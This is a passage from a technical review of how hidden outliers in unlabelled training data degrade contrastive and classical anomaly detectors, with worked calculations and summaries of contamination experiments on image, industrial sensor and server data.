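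In a test with a smaller network, AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 89.5% at a temperature of τ = 0.5 to 85.5% at τ = 0.1 and 66.7% at τ = 0.001. Sehwag and colleagues attribute the drop to the effect in the example above, where a low temperature leaves little training signal to improve the encoder's features further.

Contrastive features also work better with some scores than with others. In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) used MoCo, a method similar to SimCLR that takes its negatives from a stored queue. AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 57.4%, barely above chance, when they scored images by a density estimate in feature space, and 90.8% when they used Mahalanobis distances computed separately for each class. Part of the gain may come from the class labels, which the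 density estimate did not use. Keshtmand and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that MoCo's features vary strongly in many directions, so outliers overlap with ID data unless the score picks out the directions that matter.

### CSI and CADet: similarity to stored examples

In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) make the encoder's task harder by rotating every image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treating the four versions as different images, so the loss pushes them apart. They also train a small classifier to predict the rotation. The rotated images stand in for outliers, which the clean pool lacks.

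Their basic score compares a new image with every training image x_m:

c(x) = max_m sim(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

Here z(x) is the output of the projection head. The score c(x) is higher for inputs that look more ID, so the OOD score is −c(x). The full version sums c(x) over the four rotations and includes the rotation classifier's output for the correct rotation.

The length ‖z(x)‖ is a surprising part of the score, because NT-Xent uses only the directions of the vectors. Tack and colleagues observed that ID images get longer vectors than outliers, and that the difference becomes more useful as training continues. They suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way to make two copies of an image relatively closer. With a single class of CIFAR-10 as the ID data, similarity alone had an AUROC of 90.1%, length alone 92.7%, and their product 93.3%.

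The full CSI score reached 94.3% in this test, averaged over the ten classes, compared with 90.0% for SSD and 87.9% for plain SimCLR. Adding rotated copies as partners that the encoder must match reduced SimCLR's score to 76.5%, so the benefit comes from using them as negatives. With all of CIFAR-10 as ID data, CSI's AUROC was 99.8% against SVHN and 89.2% against CIFAR-100. Rotation does not help with images of textures, because a rotated texture is still a normal texture. Tack and colleagues got better results on such data by adding noise.

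The later method CADet (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) averages similarities instead of using the nearest example. It makes 50 altered copies of a test image and computes their average similarity to each other, m_in, and to altered copies of 300 held-out ID images, m_out. The score is m_in + γ·m_out, which is again higher for ID data. CADet uses a further 2,000 ID images to set the constant γ so that both terms vary equally.

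With ImageNet as ID data, CADet had an AUROC of 83.4% on photographs of unfamiliar plants and 82.3% on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be hard to detect. Its average was about two points below that of the best method trained with labels. CADet was much better at detecting adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, with an average AUROC of 96.1%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues left out vector length because such alterations typically increase it.

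### Outliers influence the encoder

The loss treats outliers like any other images. A batch of 512 images with π = 0.05 contains about 26 outliers. The encoder is trained to match the two copies of each outlier and separate them from the other images, and the loss pushes outliers apart most strongly when they resemble each other. Some of the training therefore goes into features that distinguish one outlier from another.

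If the encoder becomes good at matching copies of outliers in the pool, CADet's m_in rises for similar outliers at test time. Their vectors probably also become longer, which raises CSI's score. For tests with a single ID class, Sehwag and colleagues added a loss term that pulls all features towards the batch average. In a contaminated pool, this term would pull in the outliers too. These effects would all make outliers look more normal, but they are inferences from the formulas and the training procedure.

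The closest direct evidence is a footnote in the CSI paper. Tack and colleagues added images known to be OOD as extra negatives, much as in outlier exposure, and found that detection got worse. They attribute this to the contrastive loss also separating these images from each other, which detection does not require. They give no figures, and they knew which images were outliers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a contaminated pool.

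### Stored outliers become near neighbours

CSI's reliance on the nearest training example creates a more obvious weakness. If the pool contains an outlier similar to an outlying test image, the maximum in the formula falls on that outlier, and the test image is scored as familiar. This would happen even with a perfect encoder, and an encoder that groups similar outliers together makes it more likely.

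One similar example in the pool is enough to give a test outlier a high similarity score, so the number of stored outliers matters as well as their share. At π = 0.01, a pool of 5,000 images contains 50 outliers and a pool of 50,000 contains 500. As the pool grows, test outliers of any recurring type get closer neighbours in it. Collecting more data without cleaning it can therefore make the similarity part of the score less useful. This does not affect outliers unlike any in the pool.

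Storing fewer examples might reduce the harm from outliers in the pool. To save memory, Tack and colleagues grouped the training features into clusters and kept only the cluster centres. Reducing the stored vectors to 1% of the training set lowered AUROC for single CIFAR-10 classes only from 94.31% to 94.22%, but they tested this only on clean data. In a contaminated pool, averaging would dilute an outlier that shares a cluster with many inliers. However, a compact group of outliers could form its own cluster, whose centre would closely match later outliers of that type.

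A single stored outlier has less effect on CADet's averages, but many similar ones can still distort them. In Guille-Escuret and colleagues' measurements, m_out, the average similarity to the reference images, was 0.321 for ImageNet images and 0.275 for ImageNet-O, a difference of 0.046. Suppose that 15 of the 300 reference images were outliers with a similarity of 0.9 to the outliers under test. The averages would become about 0.319 and 0.306, and the difference would shrink to roughly 0.012. This example assumes that the stored outliers are near-duplicates of those under test, and a mixture of unrelated outliers would change the averages far less.

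Evidence from time series partly supports this account. *IMPACT* (2026) contaminated time-series datasets with 2 to 10% anomalies taken from the test data. It attributes the errors of competing detectors to test anomalies that resembled the contaminating ones and therefore passed as normal. This is the same mistake, but the detectors were classifiers that treated unlabelled data as normal, not contrastive methods.

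A contrastive detector for computer logs behaved less predictably. Dietz, Klede and colleagues (2026), in *ContraLog*, train encoders to predict the vector of a hidden log message from the messages around it. The predicted and actual vectors take the place of the two altered copies in the contrastive loss. The detector scores a sequence of messages by how wrong the predictions are and by how far each message lies from its nearest stored neighbour. To test contamination, the researchers relabelled some abnormal sequences as normal, with these results on logs from a distributed file system:

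| Stated contamination | 0% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal sequences detected | 74.6% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Alarms that were correct | 93.9% | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Normal sequences that raised an alarm | 5% | 12% | 33% |

The last row follows from the other two, because the test set contained equal numbers of normal and abnormal sequences. The percentages in the top row are ambiguous. Dietz and colleagues describe them as the fraction of abnormal sequences that they relabelled, and those sequences could make up a much smaller fraction of the pool.

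Stored outliers can explain why the detector missed more abnormal sequences, but not easily why it raised more false alarms. As long as the encoder stays the same, an extra stored example can only bring a normal message's nearest neighbour closer. The rise in false alarms from 5% to 33% suggests that contamination changed the encoders or disrupted the calibration of the scores, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

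*RoCA* (2025) is a contrastive detector for time series, designed for contaminated training data. Its loss includes a term for identifying anomalies hidden in the pool and learning from them.

### Outliers stretch the covariance

SSD scores a new image using the mean and variance of the training features, not individual examples, so a single outlier in the pool has little effect. But outliers shift the mean and, more importantly, inflate the variance in the direction where they differ from ID data, so distance in that direction counts for less in the score.

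Suppose that inliers and outliers both have a variance of 1 in every direction, and that their centres lie a distance d apart along one of them. If the inliers' centre is at zero, the pool has a mean of πd along that direction and a variance of 1 + π(1 − π)d². The squared Mahalanobis distance of the outliers' centre is therefore

(1 − π)²d² / (1 + π(1 − π)d²)

With d = 10 and a clean pool, the squared distance is 100. With 5% contamination, the mean moves only to 0.5, but the variance rises from 1 to 5.75, so the squared distance falls to 9.5²/5.75, or about 15.7. More extreme outliers are hardly easier to detect, because they inflate the variance further. As d grows, the squared distance approaches but never exceeds (1 − π)/π, which is 19 when π = 0.05.

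A squared distance of 15.7 would still stand out if there were only one feature, but ResNet-18, the encoder commonly used in small experiments, produces 512. The score adds up a squared deviation for each feature, and for normally distributed inliers the total has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32. On average, outliers score 100 higher than inliers (about three standard deviations) when the pool is clean, but less than 16 higher (about half a standard deviation) when it is contaminated. The outliers are still ten units away from the inliers, but random variation in the other 511 directions hides most of the difference.

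| Contamination rate π | Squared distance of the outliers' centre, d = 10 | Upper limit for any d | AUROC with 512 features, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none | 98% |
| 1% | 49 | 99 | 86% |
| 5% | 15.7 | 19 | 64% |
| 10% | 8.1 | 9 | 57% |

FPR95 rises from about 11% with a clean pool to 88% at 5% contamination. At this contamination rate, AUROC could not exceed about 66% even if the outliers were infinitely far away. A larger pool would not help, because the formula depends on the contamination rate π, not the number of images.

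These figures are calculated, not measured by running SSD, and they assume normally distributed features, a pool large enough to determine the mean and covariance exactly, and test outliers of the same type as those in the pool. Real features will deviate from this model. But the calculation does capture the property that makes SSD effective on clean data, its sensitivity to directions in which ID data hardly vary. A few outliers can increase the variance in those same directions many times over.

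Outliers of many different types do less damage. If the same 5% were split equally among ten groups, each ten units away in its own direction, the squared distance of each group's centre would be about 66, and AUROC would be 92%. An outlier displaced in a direction that none of the pool's outliers share would keep almost its full squared distance of 100. As with density estimates, the worst case is a compact group of similar outliers that also appears at test time.

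SSD can also divide the pool into several clusters and score an input by its distance to the nearest one. A separate cluster for the outliers would leave the inliers' covariance intact, but a new outlier near that cluster would look normal. Sehwag and colleagues used a single cluster in their main experiments because it worked best with the encoder's final features.

The same outliers would help the detector if they were labelled. In a variant of SSD, Sehwag and colleagues give the detector a few labelled outliers and subtract the distance to the outliers from the distance to the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and five images from each CIFAR-10 class as labelled outliers, AUROC rose from 69.6% to 78.3%. Most of the gain came from a covariance estimate suited to small samples, which alone raised AUROC to 77.1%.

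### Encoders trained elsewhere

One way to protect the encoder is not to train it on the pool. In *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data for Outlier Detection?*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) used a publicly available encoder, pretrained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, without training it further. They computed Mahalanobis distances from the features of each new ID set, as in SSD, but with several clusters that share one covariance matrix.

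On clean data, the results were mixed. The frozen encoder's AUROC was 93.8% for single classes of CIFAR-10, close to CSI's 94.3%, and 92.6% for groups of related CIFAR-100 classes, three points above CSI. With all of CIFAR-10 as ID data, it reached 98.3% against SVHN but only 81.7% against CIFAR-100, about nine points below SSD. An encoder trained on ImageNet with class labels did worse against CIFAR-100, at 70.4%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that training on the ID data may bring only marginal benefits, which fits most of their tests but not the one against CIFAR-100, where the outliers closely resemble the ID data.

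These results also cast some doubt on the idea that learning features that suit the outliers is enough to make an encoder a poor detector. ImageNet contains many kinds of dogs, yet the encoder trained on it separated cats from dogs with an AUROC of 94.8%, above the best earlier result of 89.6%. Learning such features may help an encoder separate outliers from ID data. The harm could instead come from scores that, unlike Xiao and colleagues', treat success at matching copies, or the vector length that comes with it, as a sign of normality.

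A frozen encoder removes only the first of the problems described above, because the detector still has to learn from the pool which features are normal. In a contaminated pool, a nearest-neighbour score will still match inputs to stored outliers, and outliers will still stretch a covariance matrix towards them. Xiao and colleagues computed their statistics from clean data, so their study does not measure how much protection the frozen encoder gives. With a contaminated pool, one of the several clusters they use could even form around a compact group of outliers.

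The size of the encoder may also matter. Xiao and colleagues use one that produces 2,048 features, which raises the standard deviation of inlier scores from 32 to 64. In the example with d = 10, AUROC would then be about 86% with a clean pool and 57% with 5% contamination. They found that an encoder with twice as many features performed worse on clean data, with AUROC falling from 92.6% to 87.2%. They attribute this to the difficulty of detecting outliers in so many dimensions with only 2,500 training images per test.

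A frozen encoder can reduce the amount of data that someone has to check, because training an encoder takes a large pool but a reference set can be small. CADet compares each input with only 300 images, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. A Mahalanobis distance needs more, because the ordinary covariance matrix of 2,048 features cannot be inverted with fewer than 2,049 images. A detector with a checked reference set would no longer be in the pool-only setting, but it would need far fewer clean examples than one that trains its own encoder.

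## How much detection worsens in controlled contamination experiments

To measure how much hidden outliers harm a detector, researchers usually take a data set with trusted labels and mix a known share of outliers into the training pool. They train the detector without using the outlier labels and test it on fresh data. They repeat this at several contamination rates and compare the results with those for a clean pool.

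The drop in detection performance varies widely. In one study, 10% contamination lowered the AUROC of every blindly trained detector by fewer than ten points. In another, 1% contamination lowered it by at least 15 points for every detector on one pair of data sets.

### One class of CIFAR-10 against the other nine

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the one-class test that later papers copied. One of ten classes served as ID data, outliers from all nine other classes were added to the pool, and new images from the same nine classes appeared in the test. As π rose, detection got worse for all the methods compared on CIFAR-10 and two sets of simpler images.

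*Elsa* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to newer detectors, including CSI. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so π = 0.1 means the pool contains about 560 outliers, or about 60 from each of the other nine classes. The table gives AUROC in percent. The last column shows the points lost at 10% contamination as a fraction of the detector's original lead over chance (50%).

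| Detector | Clean pool | 5% | 10% | Points lost at 10% | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 94.3 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 9.8 | 22% |
| GOAD | 88.2 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 | 14% |
| E3Outlier | 86.6 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 4.9 | 13% |
| One-class SVM | 62.0 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Deep SVDD | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 21% |
| Isolation Forest | 60.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Kernel density estimate | 59.9 | 58.1 | 57.3 | 2.6 | 26% |

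All of these figures except the E3Outlier row seem to come from Han and colleagues. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) reprinted them in *Hierarchical Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Contamination-Resistant Anomaly Detection* and added that row.

GOAD and E3Outlier alter images in several ways and train a network to tell the alterations apart. Deep SVDD trains a network to place all training images near one fixed point, and scores a new image by its distance from that point. The other three are older methods that don't use neural networks.

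CSI loses the most points but still scores highest in the group at 10% contamination. Its loss looks less unusual in the last column, where the kernel density estimate does worse and Deep SVDD does about the same. A detector that starts at 60% can't lose many points before it reaches chance, so a small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

The clean figure for CSI is identical to the one Tack and colleagues published for their own method. If Han and colleagues copied it and ran only the contaminated tests themselves, differences in training settings could account for part of the drop. But the result was similar on ImageNet-10, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes and about 1,000 training images in each, where CSI's average fell from 95% to 86% at 10% contamination. The drop varied widely between classes, with one falling only from 99% to 97% and another from 88% to 62%.

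Wang and colleagues also tested CSI on CIFAR-100 and on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Raising π from 5% to 10% lowered CSI's score by about two points on each, compared with 3.7 on CIFAR-10. They don't report results without contamination for these two datasets, so the effect of the first 5% is unknown. It may be the larger part of the loss, since on CIFAR-10 the first 5% lowered the score by 6.1 points.

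Han and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for CSI's weakness. The contrastive loss pushes different images apart, so it tends to spread the whole pool, including hidden outliers, evenly over a sphere. This leaves no empty region where outliers would stand out. To test this, they replaced the score in their own method with one based on an image's similarity to the whole training set. With aeroplanes as the ID class and 5% contamination, AUROC fell from 91.4% to 81.6%. They did not repeat the comparison with a clean pool, so the replacement score may be worse even without contamination. The loss also spreads out a clean pool, yet CSI works well there.

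### Large losses at 1% contamination

Li, Kang and Kim, in *Beyond Clean Training Data*, report much larger losses. Their main purpose was to test a method that gives suspected outliers less weight, but they also trained each detector without it. With handwritten digits from MNIST as ID data and handwritten letters from EMNIST as outliers, AUROC in percent was:

| Detector | Clean pool | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
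|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB | 100 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 59.2 | 52.1 |
| VOS | 100 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| "CSI" | 100 | 82.6 | 81.2 | – | – |
| G-ODIN | 100 | 81.4 | 81.4 | – | – |

About 540 letters in a pool of 54,000 digits were enough to lower DB's performance by 22 points. Random variation cannot explain this drop, because over ten repetitions the standard error of the mean for DB and VOS was at most 0.24 points at 1% and 2% contamination. At 10% contamination, DB was close to chance.

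The names in the table are misleading, because DB, VOS and "CSI" are all variational autoencoders (VAEs) here. A VAE estimates how probable an input is and learns by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of its training data. For "CSI", Li, Kang and Kim added the estimated log-likelihood of an image to that of an altered copy. They did not use a contrastive loss, so the fall from 100% to 82.6% is not evidence about the contrastive detector of Tack and colleagues. VOS normally trains with synthetic outliers, but this version has none. Its score is p/(1 + p), where p is the estimated likelihood, which ranks images exactly as p alone would. G-ODIN is the only exception, a classifier trained on class labels.

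Several of the results look wrong. G-ODIN has the same AUROC at 1% and 2% contamination, both alone and with each of two methods of reducing the harm, which suggests a copying error. Two VAE-based detectors, LRat and WAIC, apparently benefited from contamination. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CelebA faces as outliers, LRat's AUROC rose from 45% to 58.0% and WAIC's from 40% to 56.9% when 1% of the pool was faces. Training on faces should make them harder to detect as outliers, so the clean and contaminated figures may come from different set-ups. The study is therefore better evidence that a little contamination can do harm than of how much harm it does.

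On harder pairs of data sets, the same detectors lost only a few points. With CIFAR-10 and the faces, 1% contamination reduced DB from 63% to 58.6% and VOS from 64% to 59.8%. With ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs, as outliers, DB fell from 61.0% to 57.9% and VOS from 63.8% to 61.0%. Even before contamination, the detectors scored only 11 to 14 points above chance on these pairs. Most of the difference between easy and hard pairs disappears when the loss is measured as a share of the lead over chance. VOS lost 30% of its lead on the letters, 30% on the faces and 20% on the wildlife, while DB lost 44%, 34% and 28%.

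### Eleven detectors in a water-treatment plant

To compare types of detector, it helps to give them all the same contaminated data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, did this with 11 detectors and the SWaT data set, which records sensor and control values from a water-treatment testbed during normal operation and during attacks. They treated the attack readings as outliers and contaminated the training pool in three ways:

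- They added randomly chosen attack readings.
- They added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, so that the outliers resembled normal data.
- They changed some of the normal readings by adding a small amount of random noise.

The amounts were 1, 3, 5 and 10% of the size of the clean pool, so adding attack readings at the 10% level gives π = 9.1%.

Ozbek and colleagues report F1 instead of AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks detected), so it depends on the alarm threshold. About 12% of the readings are attacks, and most of the detectors would get an F1 of 0.22 by raising an alarm on every reading, so 0.22 is a better reference point than zero.

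| Detector | What it compares a new reading with | F1, clean pool | Largest loss in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its reconstruction of a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density around nearby training readings | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Its reconstruction of the reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| KNN | Fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
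| One-class SVM | A boundary around most of the pool | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | The main directions of variation in the pool | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | A histogram of each variable | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Clusters in the pool | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation Forest | Random splits of the pool | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| MCD | A mean and covariance that resist outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Random attack readings lowered F1 the most. At 1% contamination, it fell to about 0.40 for LOF, 0.34 for KNN, 0.31 for ABOD and 0.44 for the LSTM autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder declined gradually and reached 0.57 at 10%. The detectors that did best with clean data dropped well below mediocre ones such as PCA, unlike CSI on CIFAR-10.

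LOF, KNN and ABOD all score a reading using a handful of its nearest neighbours, so they share the weakness of CSI's nearest-example score. For KNN, five similar attack readings in the pool are enough to make a new attack look normal. The detectors that worsen less mostly use summaries of the whole pool, which 1% of the readings can hardly change.

Ozbek and colleagues' data split probably exaggerates the effect. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they assigned individual readings to training or test at random, so the training pool could contain near-duplicates of test outliers, taken moments apart during the same attack. For the LSTM autoencoder, they kept the normal data in time order and tested on the second half of the attack period. But the attack readings they added to its training pool came from the random split, which covers the whole period, so some of the test readings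 may also have been in the training pool.

Other data support the ranking of the simpler methods. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021) tested detectors on radar profiles of ships and contaminated the pool with one foreign class of ship at a time. Isolation Forest was among the most stable methods. LOF was excellent with a clean pool but highly sensitive to contamination, as were the deep detectors.

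In the water-treatment study, outliers chosen to resemble normal data often did less harm than random ones at low contamination rates, even though they blur the boundary directly. However, LOF, KNN and ABOD failed at higher rates. One likely reason for the lesser harm is that random attack readings represent all the kinds of attack in the test, while those nearest the average may represent only a few. This difference shrinks as more outliers are added. The sizes of the data sets imply that an amount equal to 1% of the full clean pool uses about 7% of the attack readings available for training, and 10% uses about 72%. At 10%, the selection must include many attacks that do not look normal.

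Noise added to normal readings had almost no effect. But its standard deviation was only 0.15 times that of each variable, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of badly corrupted sensors.

### Deliberate contamination

Ozbek and colleagues describe these changes as the work of an attacker who can alter the training data but not the test data. This attacker is fairly weak, because it chooses readings by a fixed rule that ignores time and local neighbourhoods, and it does not use the detector to find the most harmful ones. A more skilled attacker might therefore do more damage than these results show.

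A detector that tolerates randomly mislabelled data may still be easy for an attacker to manipulate. For example, PCA lost at most 0.045 in F1, but Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers distorted PCA-based detectors by shifting what the model learned as normal.

### Raising the contamination rate by removing normal data

In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, Donné, Davis and colleagues (2026) varied the contamination rate in two data sets for prognostics, the prediction of equipment failures. One is a table of measurements from Scania trucks, where the outliers are failures of the air-pressure system. The other, SMD, contains time series from server machines, with labelled anomalies.

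Their measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when outliers are rare. The table shows the relative change in AUPRC from a baseline pool that already contains the data set's own share of anomalies, 1.67% for Scania and 4.5% for SMD, so it leaves out any harm those anomalies had already done.

| Detector | Scania, 6.35% | Scania, 45.9% | SMD, 14.8% | SMD, 61.2% |
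|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | −21.0% | −55.4% | −23.5% | −29.3% |
| One-class SVM | −12.4% | −69.1% | −21.1% | −47.4% |
| Isolation Forest | −0.8% | −14.3% | −14.9% | −49.5% |

Isolation Forest was again stable on Scania, but on SMD its detection performance fell more than the autoencoder's at the highest contamination rate. Its robustness in the water-treatment and ship studies therefore does not extend to all datasets.

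Donné and colleagues raised the contamination rate by removing normal examples and keeping all the anomalies, which also shrank the pool. To go from 1.67% to 6.35% on Scania, they discarded three quarters of the normal data, and at 45.9% only about 2% of it remained. Some of the drop in detection performance may come from having too few normal examples. The experiment has no clean pool of the same reduced size, which would separate the two effects.

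The effect of contamination on SMD also differed greatly from machine to machine. To find out why, Donné and colleagues divided the average distance between normal examples by the average distance between anomalies. A low ratio means that the anomalies are widely spread. Machines with a low ratio tended to have a steeper loss when an autoencoder was trained on more contaminated data. The correlation was 0.40 over 30 data points, which means that the ratio explains 16% of the variation. (The paper describes SMD as having 28 machines and doesn't explain the extra two points.)

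This result seems to contradict the calculations for density and Mahalanobis scores, in which compact groups of outliers did the most harm. But the ratios ran from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so even the most compact anomalies were more spread out than the normal data, and the result does not apply to near-duplicates. An autoencoder may also respond differently, because learning to rebuild many kinds of anomaly could make it better at rebuilding anomalies in general. Donné and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but warn that their ratio ignores how close the anomalies are to normal data.

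### Why 1% can cost more than 10%

Differences in starting AUROC explain only part of why AUROC fell by 20 points at 1% contamination in one case but by fewer than 10 at 10% in another. At 1% contamination in the tests with letters, DB lost 44% of its lead over chance, twice the share that CSI lost on CIFAR-10 at 10%.

The type of detector matters. On the water-treatment data, the detectors' largest losses in F1 ranged from zero to 0.67, although all of them faced the same kinds of contamination. Detector type may also explain the difference between CSI and the VAEs, but none of these studies trained both on the same contaminated pool. Not all autoencoders are as fragile as those VAEs. The one that Behrendt and colleagues trained on brain scans lost 4.6 points at 3% contamination.

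In theory, a likelihood score could fail even at very low contamination rates. Suppose that a VAE modelled the pool perfectly and that letters and digits never overlapped. The density of a letter in the pool would then be π times its density among letters alone, which lowers its log-likelihood by log(1/π), or 4.6 when π = 0.01 and 2.3 when π = 0.1. Two digits can easily differ by more than that, because some are much simpler to model than others. The rarity of letters would therefore do little to stop the detector from accepting them. DB's steady fall from 78.1% at 1% contamination to 52.1% at 10% suggests that the real network learned letters only partially when there were few of them.

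The data may matter too. An AUROC of 100% for letters against digits is surprising, since a handwritten O is hard to tell from a zero. The detectors may have relied on some other difference between the two sets, such as how the images were prepared. All the letters would share that difference, so a few hundred in the pool could teach a detector to accept the rest. CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut when all its classes come from one source. Li, Kang and Kim varied the data while keeping the detectors the same, but the starting AUROC also changed, and they did not test for a shortcut.

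Both studies drew their pool outliers and test outliers from the same source, so a mismatch in source cannot explain the contrast. The pool outliers may still resemble the test outliers more closely in one study than in the other. In the CIFAR-10 test, 10% contamination adds only about 60 images of each foreign class, and photographs of one class vary a great deal. In the water-treatment data, the pool may contain a reading taken moments before the one under test. None of these studies varied this resemblance while keeping everything else the same.

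### Outliers that are not in the pool

Outliers inserted in an experiment may be easier to notice than those that remain in a real pool. A person who checks scans will usually catch a large tumour and miss a small one, whereas an experimenter who picks outliers at random inserts both. Choosing outliers that resemble normal data is more realistic, but measuring resemblance by distance from an average is only a crude way to predict which outliers a person would miss.

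Experimenters also often keep some clean, labelled data. Ozbek and colleagues used labelled attacks to set a new alarm threshold for every contaminated detector, and Donné and colleagues used labels to choose training settings. Someone with only a contaminated pool can do neither, and might get worse results from the same detector.

The largest gap is that these results do not show whether contamination with one kind of outlier makes a detector worse at finding other kinds. For example, cats in the pool might also make it worse at finding trucks. Every foreign class in the CIFAR-10 test is also in the pool, so the test measures only how well a detector finds outliers from classes it was trained to treat as normal.

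The answer would help identify the cause of the damage. If stored outliers do harm only by acting as near neighbours for similar inputs, trucks should remain as easy to detect as before, and the published losses are larger than the harm to expect for new kinds of outlier. If contamination instead damages the encoder or trains an autoencoder to reconstruct almost any input, trucks should also become harder to detect. A direct test would be to contaminate the pool with cats only, report AUROC for cats and trucks separately, and compare both with the results from a clean pool.

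Some studies come close to testing whether contamination by some classes of outlier also worsens detection of others. *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* (2024) separates "seen" from "unseen" anomalies. In its MNIST example, the digit 1 is normal, the digits 2 to 9 contaminate the pool, and 0 appears only in the test. However, the training data also include labelled examples of the seen anomalies, so this is not blind training. The ship-radar study contaminated its pool with one class at a time, but its plots average the results over the contaminating classes.

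## Removing or down-weighting suspected outliers

If hidden outliers damage a detector, an obvious remedy is to find and delete them, then train again. *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* (2022) applies this idea to photographs of factory products, in a method called SROC. A pretrained network turns every image into features. A detector learns from all the features, including those of outliers, and scores the same images. The user discards the images with the highest scores and fits a second detector to the rest. SROC assumes that most of the products are sound, because manufacturers try to minimize defects.

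It also assumes that the first detector still gives most of the outliers high scores, even though it was trained on them. Whether this holds depends largely on what a network learns first.

### Inlier priority

Inlier priority is a network's tendency to reduce its loss on inliers faster than on outliers, even though it trains on both in the same way. The term comes from *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network* (2019), which introduced the detector E3Outlier. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *E3Outlier*.

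E3Outlier alters images with operations such as rotating them or rearranging their patches, and trains a classifier to predict which operation was used. If inliers dominate the training, the classifier should give the correct operation a high probability for altered inliers and spread probability more evenly for altered outliers. One of E3Outlier's scores therefore uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With four operations, the entropy is 0.17 if the correct operation gets 97% and the others get 1% each, and 1.39, the highest possible value, if every operation gets 25%.

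E3Outlier is designed to find outliers in the pool it was trained on, and Wang and colleagues report that its AUROC on this task is 10 to 30 points higher than that of competing methods. So outliers often remain recognisable after a network has trained on them. But 10% contamination still lowered E3Outlier's score on new images by about five points in the CIFAR-10 test.

A short calculation shows why inliers have an advantage. Training lowers the average loss on the pool, (1 − π)L_in + πL_out. Let g_in and g_out be the gradients of L_in and L_out, which point in the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A small training step of size η lowers the two losses by approximately

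L_in: η[(1 − π)|g_in|² + π g_in·g_out]

L_out: η[π|g_out|² + (1 − π) g_in·g_out]

If the average gradients of inliers and outliers are equally long and at right angles, the loss on inliers falls (1 − π)/π times as fast as the loss on outliers, where π is the fraction of outliers. At π = 0.05, that is 19 times as fast. Wang and colleagues offer a longer theoretical analysis, but the area chair at NeurIPS, which accepted the 2019 paper, considered it unnecessary because they thought it obvious that a group's gradient grows with the number of its members.

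The advantage disappears when inliers and outliers benefit from learning the same thing, because g_in·g_out is then large and both losses fall together. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer gave the example of an operation that shifts an image and fills the gap with zeros. A network can recognise the shift from the blank strip, whatever the image shows.

Similar outliers are another problem because their gradients point the same way and add up, whereas those of unrelated outliers partly cancel. At π = 0.05 and with g_in and g_out at right angles, the outliers' loss falls as fast as the inliers' if g_out is about 4.4 times as long as g_in. Late in training, the loss on inliers has little further to fall, so g_in shrinks and outliers account for more of each step.

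Factory defects often meet these conditions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* that anomalies often make up less than 5% of industrial training data and typically cover less than 1% of an image. The defects also take many forms, such as scratches, worn material and assembly errors, while defect-free products look much alike. An archive with many copies of one faulty image would be a much worse case.

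### Refinement by several detectors

SROC relies on one detector, which may have memorised the very outliers it is supposed to find. Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, use several detectors and also retrain the encoder. Their method, SRR, works as follows:

1. Divide the pool at random into K separate parts, and train a one-class classifier on the encoder's features for each part.
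2. Let every classifier score the whole pool and flag the γ% of inputs with the highest scores.
3. Keep an input only if none of the K classifiers flags it.
4. Train the encoder further on the inputs that remain, with a self-supervised task such as contrastive learning.
5. Return to the full pool and repeat until the encoder's loss stops improving. Then refine the pool once more and train the final detector.

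Each outlier belongs to only one part, so the other K − 1 classifiers have never trained on it. SRR keeps an input only if none of the classifiers flags it. With K = 5 and γ = 10, it removes 10% of the pool if all the classifiers flag the same inputs and 50% if no two flag the same input. Because each round starts from the full pool, an inlier removed by mistake can return once the encoder has improved.

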